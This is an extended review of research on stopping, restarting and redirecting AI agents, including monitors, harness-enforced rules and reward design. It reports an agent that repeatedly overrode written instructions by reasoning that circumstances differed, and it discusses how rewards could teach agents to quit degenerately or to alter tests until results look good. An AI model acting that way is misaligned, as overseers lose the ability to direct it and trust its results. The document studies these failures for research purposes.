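A monitor that detects only whether a task is hard will trigger retries where they are least useful. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Nine in ten failures will then be on hard tasks, where a retry will usually fail too. The rest will be on easy tasks, where a retry would usually work, but the monitor will not flag them.

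Bad runs are common enough for retries to be worthwhile. Shi and Assunção studied repeated runs by two older Llama models and attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task and 42% to differences between runs. But an agent that restarts early loses the work it has done. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and found that letting the agent continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 configurations. Restarts guided by a monitor did slightly better than random ones, almost entirely because the monitor tended not to restart easy tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports using 15% to 20% fewer tokens when aiming to stop no more than 5% of successful runs.

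Interrupting an agent can do harm even if the predictions are good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or sent a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts, one model's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5% with these interventions. The AUROC came from only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect their difficulty, but they attribute most of the harm to the model's poor handling of interruptions.

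They calculate that intervening helps only if

failure rate without intervention > d / (r + d)

where r is now the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a simulated household, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time in a trial of 50 tasks, and in the full test the most reliable gain was 2.8 percentage points.

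### How accurate a monitor would need to be

An agent with a fixed token budget can choose its tasks more carefully instead of stopping weak runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two approaches by replaying recorded runs. With 2 million tokens, an agent that took 500 tasks in turn solved 53. An agent that favoured tasks with a good chance of success relative to the tokens they needed solved 162. It estimated these chances from another model's results, but it also knew the average number of tokens each task needed, which a real agent would have to guess.

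They then simulated monitors of different accuracies on a separate set of runs, to find when stopping runs early would solve more tasks than good task selection alone. A monitor that checked after five turns needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. In another dataset, even perfect predictions didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

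The requirement is probably so high because an agent that has chosen its tasks well has few failing runs to stop. The opening example has the same problem when 70 of the 100 projects would succeed. So 0.84 and 0.93 aren't general requirements for a monitor. A monitor may need less accuracy if the agent can't choose easier tasks, or if its failures are more expensive.

### Why confidence becomes useful late

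A harness can ask the agent how confident it is instead of relying on a trained monitor. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models give a confidence score from 0 to 100 at each step while answering difficult questions, most of which required long web searches.

Confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. The agents also overestimated their chances, with an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point when only 31% of the runs succeeded.

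Li and colleagues attribute much of the early weakness to path switching, or dropping one direction of search for another. They found it in 87% of runs on one set of web questions, averaging 8.5 switches per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and after the fourth it found the right man. A rule that stopped runs with falling confidence might have ended this one just before it succeeded.

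Hard questions probably cause both more switching and less reliable confidence, so Li and colleagues divided the questions by difficulty. In every group, the AUROC rose from between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before an agent's last switch to between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. This supports their explanation, but a harness can't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during a run whether the latest switch will be the last.

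The wording of the question may also have mattered, because the agent in the main experiments rated whether its next step would produce useful information, not whether the run would succeed. But when Li and colleagues asked one model about the final answer instead, using two different wordings, they saw the same late improvement.

Confidence predicted outcomes better halfway through command-line tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents switched direction less often in these tasks, perhaps because their earlier commands had changed files and limited what they could do next. However, these figures compare runs across different tasks, so part of the advantage may come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

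An outside observer may notice that a run is failing before the agent does. Li and colleagues had a second model look for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the web questions, the second model's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### Whether the findings conflict

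These findings mostly address different questions. Liang and colleagues asked whether stopping some runs is cheaper than finishing them all. Stopping a failing run saves the same amount whether the task is too hard or the agent made a mistake. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked whether a monitor can distinguish a bad attempt from a good one at the same task, and whether it helps an agent that already chooses its tasks well. StopLoss can therefore save money in the first comparison even if it would fail both of the other tests.

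Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a monitor that detects only difficulty just filters tasks late, and that rejecting hard tasks before starting would use fewer resources. That is true if the difficulty is as easy to detect beforehand, but sometimes it isn't. On the 67,000 runs mentioned earlier, a predictor based on the task description and the software project had an AUROC of 0.62 across all tasks. One based on the early turns of the run reached 0.66 to 0.67, though it couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task. A short trial can therefore reveal a little more about a task's difficulty than was known beforehand. But in another dataset, the benchmark's difficulty labels predicted failure better than the early turns did.

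Recognising a hard task may be the more useful ability for an agent deciding whether to drop a line of inquiry. In the running example, the agent quits because the idea probably can't work, in which case every attempt will fail. The poor results within a task matter more for an agent deciding whether to restart.

An agent may correctly judge that its current line of inquiry is hopeless, switch to another and succeed. Its low confidence would then have been a poor predictor of the run's outcome, even though it was justified for the line the agent dropped. Li and colleagues measured only how well confidence predicted the run's final answer, so confidence could still help an agent decide when to switch.

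### Research without an answer key

All these monitors were tested on tasks with checkable answers, so their results carry over most easily to research with a clear rule for success and an early measurement. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimisers (methods for adjusting a model's weights during training) to adopt. To pass, an optimiser had to reach a lower error than the baseline and train no more than 25% slower. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of the nine couldn't pass. A careful schedule would have settled the question in 4 hours, but the agent completed all 50 training runs and took 19 hours to reach the correct answer.

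The early measurements were enough to rule out the eight optimisers under the stated rule, so the agent didn't need to predict anything. Pakhomov and colleagues selected tasks on which agents waste time, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in research. It does suggest that the kill criterion for a long experiment should cover early measurements, which the agent must check while the experiment is running.

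Open-ended research often has no such rule. A monitor like StopLoss learns from thousands of finished runs, each with a known outcome. For research papers, the outcomes would have to come from reviewers, who disagree and may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar. A monitor trained on their verdicts could learn to stop unusual projects. Even if the verdicts were reliable, there are reasons to stop besides success or failure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists stopping when the competing hypotheses have been distinguished well enough, when further experiments are expected to provide little information, and when the problem turns out to need a different formulation.

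False kills also do more harm when discoveries are more valuable. If a success in the opening example were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the monitor would have to stop more than 99 failures for every success it stopped to produce a net gain. Showing that a monitor stops successes this rarely takes a lot of data. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a monitor must be tested on 299 successful runs, and stop none of them, to show with 95% confidence that it keeps at least 99% of successes. Garikaparthi and colleagues' research agent beat the baselines in 1 of 15 runs, and at that rate it would take about 4,500 runs to collect 299 successes.

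An alarm could still be useful if it prompted a test instead of ending the project. In the opening example, the imperfect monitor flags 66 projects, six of which would succeed. Suppose the agent could spend 2 units per flagged project on a test that showed for certain whether it would fail. If the agent then stopped only the 60 real failures, the net return would be 1,468 units, compared with 1,060 for stopping all 66. Research tests are seldom that reliable, but even an imperfect one could be worth 2 units when stopping a project that would have succeeded loses 90.

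## Which stopping rules work when they are built around the agent?

An agent may recognise that its work is failing and carry on anyway. Its developers can write a stopping rule into its instructions or build one into the harness, which applies the rule whether or not the agent agrees. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, compared the two approaches using a search tool they could deliberately break. Written instructions worked only partly or not at all. Every model did better with a broken tool when the harness enforced the rule.

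### Agents that know a tool is broken

The agents answered questions that each required two separate facts and came with ten paragraphs. They had eight actions per question, including searches, word look-ups and the final answer. When the tool was broken, it returned paragraphs about something else. In some versions it stayed broken, and in others it recovered after one to three failures, broke down from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. An agent that always quit early, or never quit, would therefore do badly in some versions.

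After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked a copy of the agent whether the result had been useful, and the agent never saw this question. Wherever these judgements were recorded, the copies called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they had no actions left.

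Stopping would have helped, because the agents could answer some of the questions from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on each of 284 questions. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 of them right, whereas it answered only one when left to continue.

Some agents may have kept searching because they expected the tool to recover, but this can't explain all the results. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own stated probabilities favoured answering.

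### Separating evidence from the clock

A success rate can't show why an agent stopped. One that answers after enough useless results may score the same as one that waits for its last action. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of a run, using what they call the time-matched contrast:

contrast = chance of answering if every result so far seemed useless − chance of answering if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful

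Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one history it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second one useful. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row will answer in the first history and continue in the second, so its contrast is positive. An agent that waits for the deadline will continue in both, and one that always stops after five results will answer in both, so both agents have a contrast of zero. A negative contrast means the agent is more likely to answer once it has found something useful, which can be sensible but isn't a response to a broken tool.

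The contrast covers decisions after three to six results, but a five-result rule makes no difference after three or four, so a simulated agent that followed the rule scored 0.38 instead of 1. The table gives the contrast for four openly available models.

| Model | No addition | Budget stated | Price stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
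| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

### What instructions changed

Telling the agents how many actions they had left made the three smaller models answer more often, but mostly with their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches with a broken tool and did not get more answers right.

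The instructions in the "rule stated" column told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule, and only partly. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them use the count to decide when to stop either. Letting a model reason at length before acting made it stop sooner, but for the wrong reason. When the tool recovered after two failures, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result.

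Claude Haiku 4.5 is a partial exception. When it was told that each search deducted 0.05 points and a right answer earned 1 point, its success rate was 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. However, it answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, and these runs had fewer formatting failures than the earlier ones. Stating a penalty for each search may be enough if the agent can safely guess, but it doesn't teach the agent to recognise a dead end.

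Agents doing research also ignore written rules. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One agent had written instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent tested it again at least six times, each time reasoning that the circumstances were different.

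### What the harness changed

Under the enforced rule, the harness allowed the agent only to answer after five useless results in a row. Averaged over all versions of the tool, success rates rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget didn't delay their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its stopping partly on the evidence without the rule. It gained 11 points when the tool stayed broken, but its overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

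The timing of the stops mattered. Success was 1 to 3 points lower when the harness acted on equally frequent random signals. A simple program that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the model's own signal.

Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often with a stated budget alone than with the enforced rule, because its main fault was answering too early. For every model, combining the two worked about as well as the better one alone, and sometimes better.

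This test used question answering, and a stopping rule is harder to set for research because a disappointing experiment may still be informative, whereas an irrelevant paragraph is easy to recognise. The question-answering agent could also fall back on its memory, while a research agent that drops its only idea may have nothing to report. The benefit of stopping depends on that fallback. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with true-or-false claims, where a guess is right half the time, the enforced rule raised success by 13 to 20 points.

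The limit of five also suited the tool. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit using practice questions, and in the main tests the tool never recovered after more than three failures, so a long run of failures was strong evidence that it would stay broken. Nobody has comparable figures for how long research ideas fail before they work.

### What a new run should inherit

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rarely started over, but a harness can restart an agent automatically. Its designers must decide what to keep from the old run, which may contain both useful work and the mistake that ruined it.

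*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested a stopping rule on programming tasks. A small monitor read the task and the agent's last eight steps. When it predicted failure, the harness let the agent finish its current edit, waited until five steps had passed without another edit, and then stopped the run. A new run of the same model received the old code changes but none of the old conversation. The harness did not apply the changes at first and labeled them unverified. The new agent could inspect, apply or ignore them.

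The model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6% of tasks without interruption. Across 500 runs on 100 tasks, the monitor stopped 194 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. The table compares the two kinds of restart, using counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Restart with the old edits | Restart with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost through a wrong stop | 7 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Failures turned into successes | 33 of 114 | 23 of 114 |
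| Overall success rate | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| Extra tokens compared with one ordinary run | 44% | 18% |

Restarting without the old edits rescued 23 runs and ruined 22, a net gain of one. Keeping the edits helped mainly by protecting runs that the monitor should not have interrupted. The harness lost about 15 of the 80 successes when it stopped runs immediately, compared with 7 when it waited for the edits to settle.

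The developers chose not to have a model summarise the old work for the new agent because they had noticed that long summaries caused anchoring, in which the new agent adopts the old one's faulty reasoning. Code edits carry less of that reasoning, and the agent can test them. This explanation is plausible, but the main results include no restart with a written summary. In the closest comparison, a second model sent the agent written corrections during the run, which reduced Qwen3.6-27B's success rate to 63.4% but raised a smaller model's.

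Other evidence favours passing on more, since most of the models that Li and colleagues tested did worse without their history. Research also produces negative results that don't appear in the final code, and a new run without a record of them may repeat the same experiments. A sensible compromise would be to pass on the code and each experiment's settings and score, but leave out the old agent's explanation of why the approach failed. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on research.

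### A loop that can reject and reopen

So far the harness has only stopped agents that continued for too long. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an outside loop that can also send an agent back to work. A separate program watches the run and, when results are finished, sends a summary to a second language model, the judge, which advises whether to accept the result, reject it or continue the search.

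They used the loop on a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires around the world. The agent had to improve the model's overall score without writing special rules for particular regions. It produced two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in score for northern forests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

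The difference in overall score was within the noise, but the aggressive candidate made much worse predictions for northern forests. The judge rejected it because of the regional results, whereas an agent that chose by overall score would have kept it. Kill criteria based on an average have the same problem, since the average can improve while part of what it measures gets much worse.

The loop also reopened searches that the agent had tried to end. In one run, the agent had to try combinations of mechanisms it had skipped, and it still kept the original model. In another, the agent tried to finish with a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and the loop made it keep working. Instructions can't do this, because an agent that has stopped is no longer reading them. An outside loop could also have reopened the run in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* that ended after 65 seconds without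 an experiment.

Srinivasan and Paragiri's clearest result is a single case, with a few logged examples of reopened searches. They don't show how often the loop improves the outcome. The judge was also the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so it could miss the same errors. A loop that can always require more work also needs a limit, or it will cause the false continues that a stopping rule should prevent.

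### How existing research systems decide to go on

The simplest rule lets the agent drop any number of failed changes but never end the project. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a widely copied program for automated experiments, follows this rule, according to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*. The agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. If the program crashes, the agent tries a few fixes before dropping the change.

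Many systems set a maximum number of attempts. *EvoScientist* (2026) sets one for each of its four stages, from the first working program to the final checks. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that develops four versions of an idea in parallel and allows 12 iterations for the first stage. A cap limits the loss from a hopeless idea, but it does not depend on the results. An agent that reaches its cap stops even if its last three iterations all brought large gains.

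In other systems, a model decides whether to continue. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe a biology system in which one agent decides after each cycle whether to carry on or pause for a person. It pauses if findings contradict each other, if the next steps would lead in incompatible directions, or if more work would add little. By default it runs for at most 5 cycles. A fully autonomous version runs for up to 20 and ends sooner only if the planning agent proposes no further steps, which is taken to mean that the objective has been reached. The system has no separate way to conclude that an idea has failed.

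### Changing direction after repeated failures

A harness can also count failures and make the agent try something else. *What to Do When Stuck*, a lecture from an online course on research agents, recommends a new strategy after three iterations without improvement and a completely different approach after five. For example, an agent that has failed three times to sort a list faster should try a different sorting algorithm, and after five failures it should ask whether the list needs sorting at all.

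The right limit on consecutive failures depends on how often a good approach produces an improvement. In the logs that *Rehearse* analysed, 43% of changes from the sixth iteration onwards helped. At that rate, any three attempts in a row will all fail about 19% of the time, even though the approach is still productive. If only 10% of changes help, the figure is 73%, so an agent with a limit of three would abandon good approaches most of the time.

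In Chandran and colleagues' more expensive system, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. A second model, the critic, stepped in if the best score had risen by less than 8% over five iterations. They adjusted this limit from experience, because waiting for only three iterations made the critic react to noise and waiting for eight wasted computing time.

The score measured how often the system's six suggestions included the customer's next purchase. It had stalled at 5.48% when the critic advised the agent to stop adjusting the model and give it better information about which books people bought together. Three iterations later the score was 5.98%, and it eventually reached 6.90%. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison, so the agent might have found the same improvement without the critic.

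Outside advice may be most useful after a setback. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent became cautious when its first bold idea failed, and each cautious choice led to another. They believe the agent would have stayed cautious without outside prompting.

### Searching a tree of experiments

Tree search lets a system keep several versions of an experiment open, extend any of them, and drop a weak one by no longer choosing it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system that extends several versions at a time. It picks a broken version to repair with a fixed probability, and otherwise refines a working one. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) instead describes a system in which a language model inspects earlier experiments and chooses which one to extend.

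The tree still needs a rule for moving on. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), The AI Scientist finishes its first stage when a basic prototype runs, and its second when training has stabilized and the experiments have run successfully on at least two datasets. Both conditions check that the experiments work properly, so an idea that brings no improvement can meet them as easily as a good one.

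### A rule against giving up early

Du and Chung built the opposite kind of rule into Station, a system in which six agents choose their own research directions. Each agent must commit to a direction for at least 60 turns, a fifth of the run. A supervising agent rejects nearly all requests to change sooner, even if the requesting agent reports bugs or negative results. Every 50 turns, each agent must also review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. The review includes questions about whether it is switching too readily and whether it is stuck.

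Station's agents rediscovered 75.8% of a published paper's findings about how a game-playing AI makes plans, and 57.9% without the supervisor and the reviews. The largest losses were in experiments that built on earlier discoveries, where an agent that switches early would probably fall short. Du and Chung removed both features together, in three runs on one question, so we can't tell from the result how much the commitment contributed by itself.

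Few of these rules have had a controlled test, and the best evidence comes from tasks that are easier to score than research.

| Rule | Described by | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after five useless results | Zhang and colleagues | Controlled tests on question answering and fact checking |
| Restart with the old code edits | *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* | Controlled tests on programming |
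| Commit for 60 turns and review every 50 | Du and Chung | Controlled test of both together on one research question |
| Call in a critic when gains stall | Chandran and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison in one project |
| Let an outside judge reject or reopen | Srinivasan and Paragiri | One clear case and a few logged examples |
| Pause on listed conditions, or after 5 cycles | Weidener and colleagues | None, since they tested only the data-analysis agent |
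| Switch after three failures and again after five | *What to Do When Stuck* | None reported |

The caps on attempts and the fixed chance of repairing broken code are also best treated as conventions, because a good result from a whole system doesn't show that its stopping rule was right.

### The objection from slow starters

A fixed rule will sometimes end a line of inquiry just before it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a search tool that recovered after exactly five failures, by which point the enforced rule had already made the agent answer. Success fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B. Successive halving has the same weakness. Station's results suggest that agents may abandon difficult questions too soon even without an enforced rule.

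But having no rule also loses successes. The enforced rule raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 15 points when the tool stayed broken and lowered it by 21 points when the tool recovered after five failures. If those were the only two possibilities, the rule would raise the average success rate as long as fewer than about 41% of the tools recovered. For Qwen3-32B, the threshold is about 64%. The objection is therefore strongest in fields where late recoveries are common.

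A minimum commitment like Station's protects poor ideas as well as good ones that are slow to show results. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Making an agent spend a fifth of its run on one of those would waste much of its time.

A better protection is to start counting days only when success becomes possible. Suppose the agent in the running example must spend five days building tools before it can test its idea. If it still quits on day 14, it abandons 41% of workable ideas and earns 4.7 units on average. If it allows 14 days after the tools are ready, it abandons 25% and earns 6.1.

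The harness can also make a wrong stop easier to reverse. In the programming tests, 73 of the 80 runs that the monitor wrongly stopped still succeeded when restarted with their earlier edits. A research harness could similarly make the saved work on a dropped idea available to a later run.

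## How could agents be trained to quit or redesign at the right time?

Training can teach an agent never to quit, or to quit at once, depending on the score it gets for stopping. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it led to a high score. Suppose an agent scores 1 for success, 0 for failure and q for an honest stop, where it ends the run and admits that it has no solution. If it must choose between finishing and stopping, it should stop once its chance of success falls below q.

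Suppose an agent earns 1 for succeeding, 0 for failing and q for stopping. If q is zero, the agent never gains by stopping, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth more than nothing. Now suppose q is 0.2 and the agent initially succeeds 15% of the time. If it can't tell early on which attempts are going well, it averages 0.15 by trying and 0.2 by stopping, so it learns to stop immediately. Training then has no more successes to reinforce, and the agent never gets better, even if practice would have raised its success rate to 60%. Developers could try to avoid this by starting with a lower q, such as 0.05, and raising it as the agent improves.

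Charging the agent for each step gives it a reason to stop even when q is zero. It should then stop if

chance of success < q + cost per step × expected number of steps left

| Reward for stopping (q) | Cost per step | Steps left | Stop if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any number | never stop |
| 0.2 | 0 | any number | 20% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 30% |
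| 0.2 | 0.01 | 30 | 50% |

With these numbers, an agent would give up on the long project in the last row despite a 45% chance of success, so developers who want it to attempt such work must increase the reward for success. In the running example, a reward of 20 units for stopping honestly would make the agent quit after 11 days instead of 14.

### Stopping an answer partway through

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, applied this idea to language models that reason through a problem before answering. They let the model abstain at any point, which ends its answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward, the q of the example above. Under their rule, the model abstains as soon as the chance that its finished answer will be right falls below q.

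They prove that, if the estimate of this chance is exact, the rule never does worse on average than finishing every answer. The rule can still do worse than waiting, because an unpromising attempt sometimes recovers. For example, if an agent has a 15% chance of success and q is 0.2, the rule makes it stop now and collect 0.2. If one more step, taken without penalty, would reveal for certain whether the attempt will succeed, taking that step first would yield an average of 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.32.

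Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible, but only for a model that already writes the best answer it can. Such a model gains no information about its prospects by waiting. A research agent often runs an experiment to get that information, so this rule could make it skip worthwhile pilot studies.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers had a model write complete answers, marked each one right or wrong, and gave every point in an answer that same label. They then trained a probe, a very small network, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. A fixed rule used the probe's estimate to stop the model, and the model itself was not trained to quit.

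The probe worked well on difficult mathematics. Without stopping early, a small model called Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a single fixed point. But on 1,000 problems, the rule would discard 96 of the 160 right answers along with 804 wrong ones. Leaving aside the tokens saved, this is worthwhile only if each honest stop is worth more than about 0.11 of a right answer.

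A probe trained on school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. A single reward for stopping is harder to transfer to research. Davidov and colleagues note that a nearly solved problem may deserve more work even when confidence is moderate. The value of stopping also varies in research, since a well-supported negative result is much more useful than a report that the agent ran out of ideas.

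### Forecasting what more work would bring

An agent deciding whether to continue needs to know how its chances would change with different amounts of further work. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, trained a small add-on to a language model to forecast this. It reads the reasoning so far and predicts the expected score after another 512 tokens, another 1,024, and so on up to 8,192. The model should continue if, for at least one of these lengths,

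forecast chance of success × (1 − best score so far) > cost per token × number of extra tokens

In this invented example, the model has no answer yet and 1,000 tokens cost 0.05.

| Extra tokens | Forecast chance of success | Cost | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 0.025 | −0.005 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 4,000 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A model that looked only 500 tokens ahead would stop, but the full forecast shows that a longer effort is worthwhile. If the model already had an answer with an expected score of 0.6, another 4,000 tokens would add 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. That is less than the 0.20 penalty for using them, so the model should stop. The rule implements the index that Achille and Soatto proposed for choosing between continuing, branching and restarting.

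To create training data, Zabounidis and colleagues let each model reason at full length, cut the record at regular intervals, and had the model answer from each cut to measure how well it would have done by stopping there. On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B used 26% less computation with this method than with fixed cut-offs, for the same accuracy. But the forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, which wasted work. Collecting the data also took a lot of computation, even though each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens.

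### Alarms that come late

Agents that act over many turns are slow to recognise failure. *BAGEN* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching, software repairs, and managing a simulated warehouse. The team recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own run one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to either estimate how much more budget it would need or declare success impossible.

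On runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, ending each run when the model first predicted "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, though it would also have cut off a few runs that went on to succeed.

These averages hide large differences between tasks:

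| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 |
| Software repairs | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

The warehouse had no natural pass mark, so the team chose targets and budgets that would make half the recorded runs fail. Its large savings and frequent false alarms may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary projects. The software repairs are closer to research, and there the models raised no false alarms in 512 checks each. But the alarms stopped only 5 to 12 failed runs per model, and the savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask the questions.

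The team also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions for Sokoban. Before training, it correctly predicted whether success was still possible only 25.5% of the time, on a test where half the positions were winnable. Fine-tuning it to copy correct answers for 794 examples raised its accuracy to about 90%.

Longer fine-tuning changed which mistakes the model made. In one version, after two passes through the examples, it recognised every winnable position but only 75% of the hopeless ones. After five passes, it recognised 94% of the winnable positions and 87% of the hopeless ones, so it wrongly continued less often but wrongly quit more often.

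Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning mainly improved the model's estimates of how many more tokens it would need. In one case, the share of its estimated ranges that contained the true number rose from 37% to 47%. Its accuracy in judging whether success was possible stayed at about 90%.

Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning collapsed, and the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. The rewards help explain why. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and an accurate, narrow range for a winnable position earned up to 1.8. Because half the positions were hopeless, always answering "impossible" averaged 0.10. Perfect answers would have averaged 1.0, but the untrained model averaged only 0.02, so giving up was an immediate improvement. This resembles the trap in the opening example, although *BAGEN* rewarded stopping only when it was correct. The two best fine-tuned versions that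 went on to reinforcement learning already scored 0.21 and 0.28, which probably helped them avoid the collapse.

The training also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when they moved to another. A model trained on software repairs was right about the outcome only 29% of the time, and nearly half of its answers didn't follow the required format. A model that has learned when to give up on a puzzle may therefore need separate training for research.

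### What is missing for research

Researchers can let a model finish thousands of math answers and grade them in minutes, but an abandoned line of inquiry leaves no result to grade. A forecaster trained only on lines that agents had finished would learn much less about the ideas they wrongly dropped than about the ones they were willing to continue.

The feedback is also slow and expensive. *BAGEN* used 16 attempts at each prompt for reinforcement learning. Sixteen attempts at one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions could use up to $48,000 of model budget and 96 days of agent time, and experts would then have to grade 16 papers. Each grade would cover hundreds of decisions, without showing whether the agent was wrong to drop an idea on the first day.

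Rewarding a sound redesign is even harder. If the reward depends on getting a better result, the agent can learn to change its test until the result looks good. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, ten independent tests of a useless idea will produce at least one positive result about 40% of the time.

A better reward would depend on the quality of the agent's test, whatever its result. To measure that quality, developers could plant a known effect in some datasets and leave it out of others. Suppose the agent's original test finds the effect in 6 of 20 datasets that contain it, and its redesigned test finds it in 18. The redesign would earn a reward if it also raised no more false alarms than the original on the datasets without the effect. This suggestion would need testing, and developers would have to vary the planted effects so that the agent didn't simply learn to recognise them.

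### A proposal for labelling dropped ideas

Branching from saved states could supply the missing labels. This is a proposal, not an established way to train research agents, though Re-FORC does something similar when it samples answers from different points in one line of reasoning. It could work as follows:

1. Choose some decisions at random, including ones where the agent wanted to drop its idea, and save its files, history and remaining budget.
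2. Start several copies from each saved state, and tell some to continue, some to redesign the test and some to switch ideas.
3. Give every copy the same budget, and compare the average results after subtracting the resources used.
4. Use these averages to train a forecaster, or reward the agent for choosing the option that did best.

The result for one decision might look like this, with a success worth 100 units:

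| Option | Copies that succeeded | Average return | Average cost | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 of 8 | 12.5 | 16 | −3.5 |
| Redesign | 3 of 8 | 37.5 | 18 | 19.5 |
| Switch | 2 of 8 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Stop | none needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redesigning did best, but the difference between three successes and two could easily be luck. An agent rewarded for a single comparison would often learn to make the wrong choice, while a forecaster trained on thousands of such decisions could average out much of this noise.

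Checking an abandoned idea properly would take a lot of work. In the running example, one copy of the agent that worked for ten more days would miss a workable idea 37% of the time. Eight independent copies would all miss it only about one time in 3,000, but if the idea couldn't work, they would use 160 units to find out, which is more than the idea's prize of 100. Developers could therefore check only a small sample of decisions this way, preferably on short research tasks.

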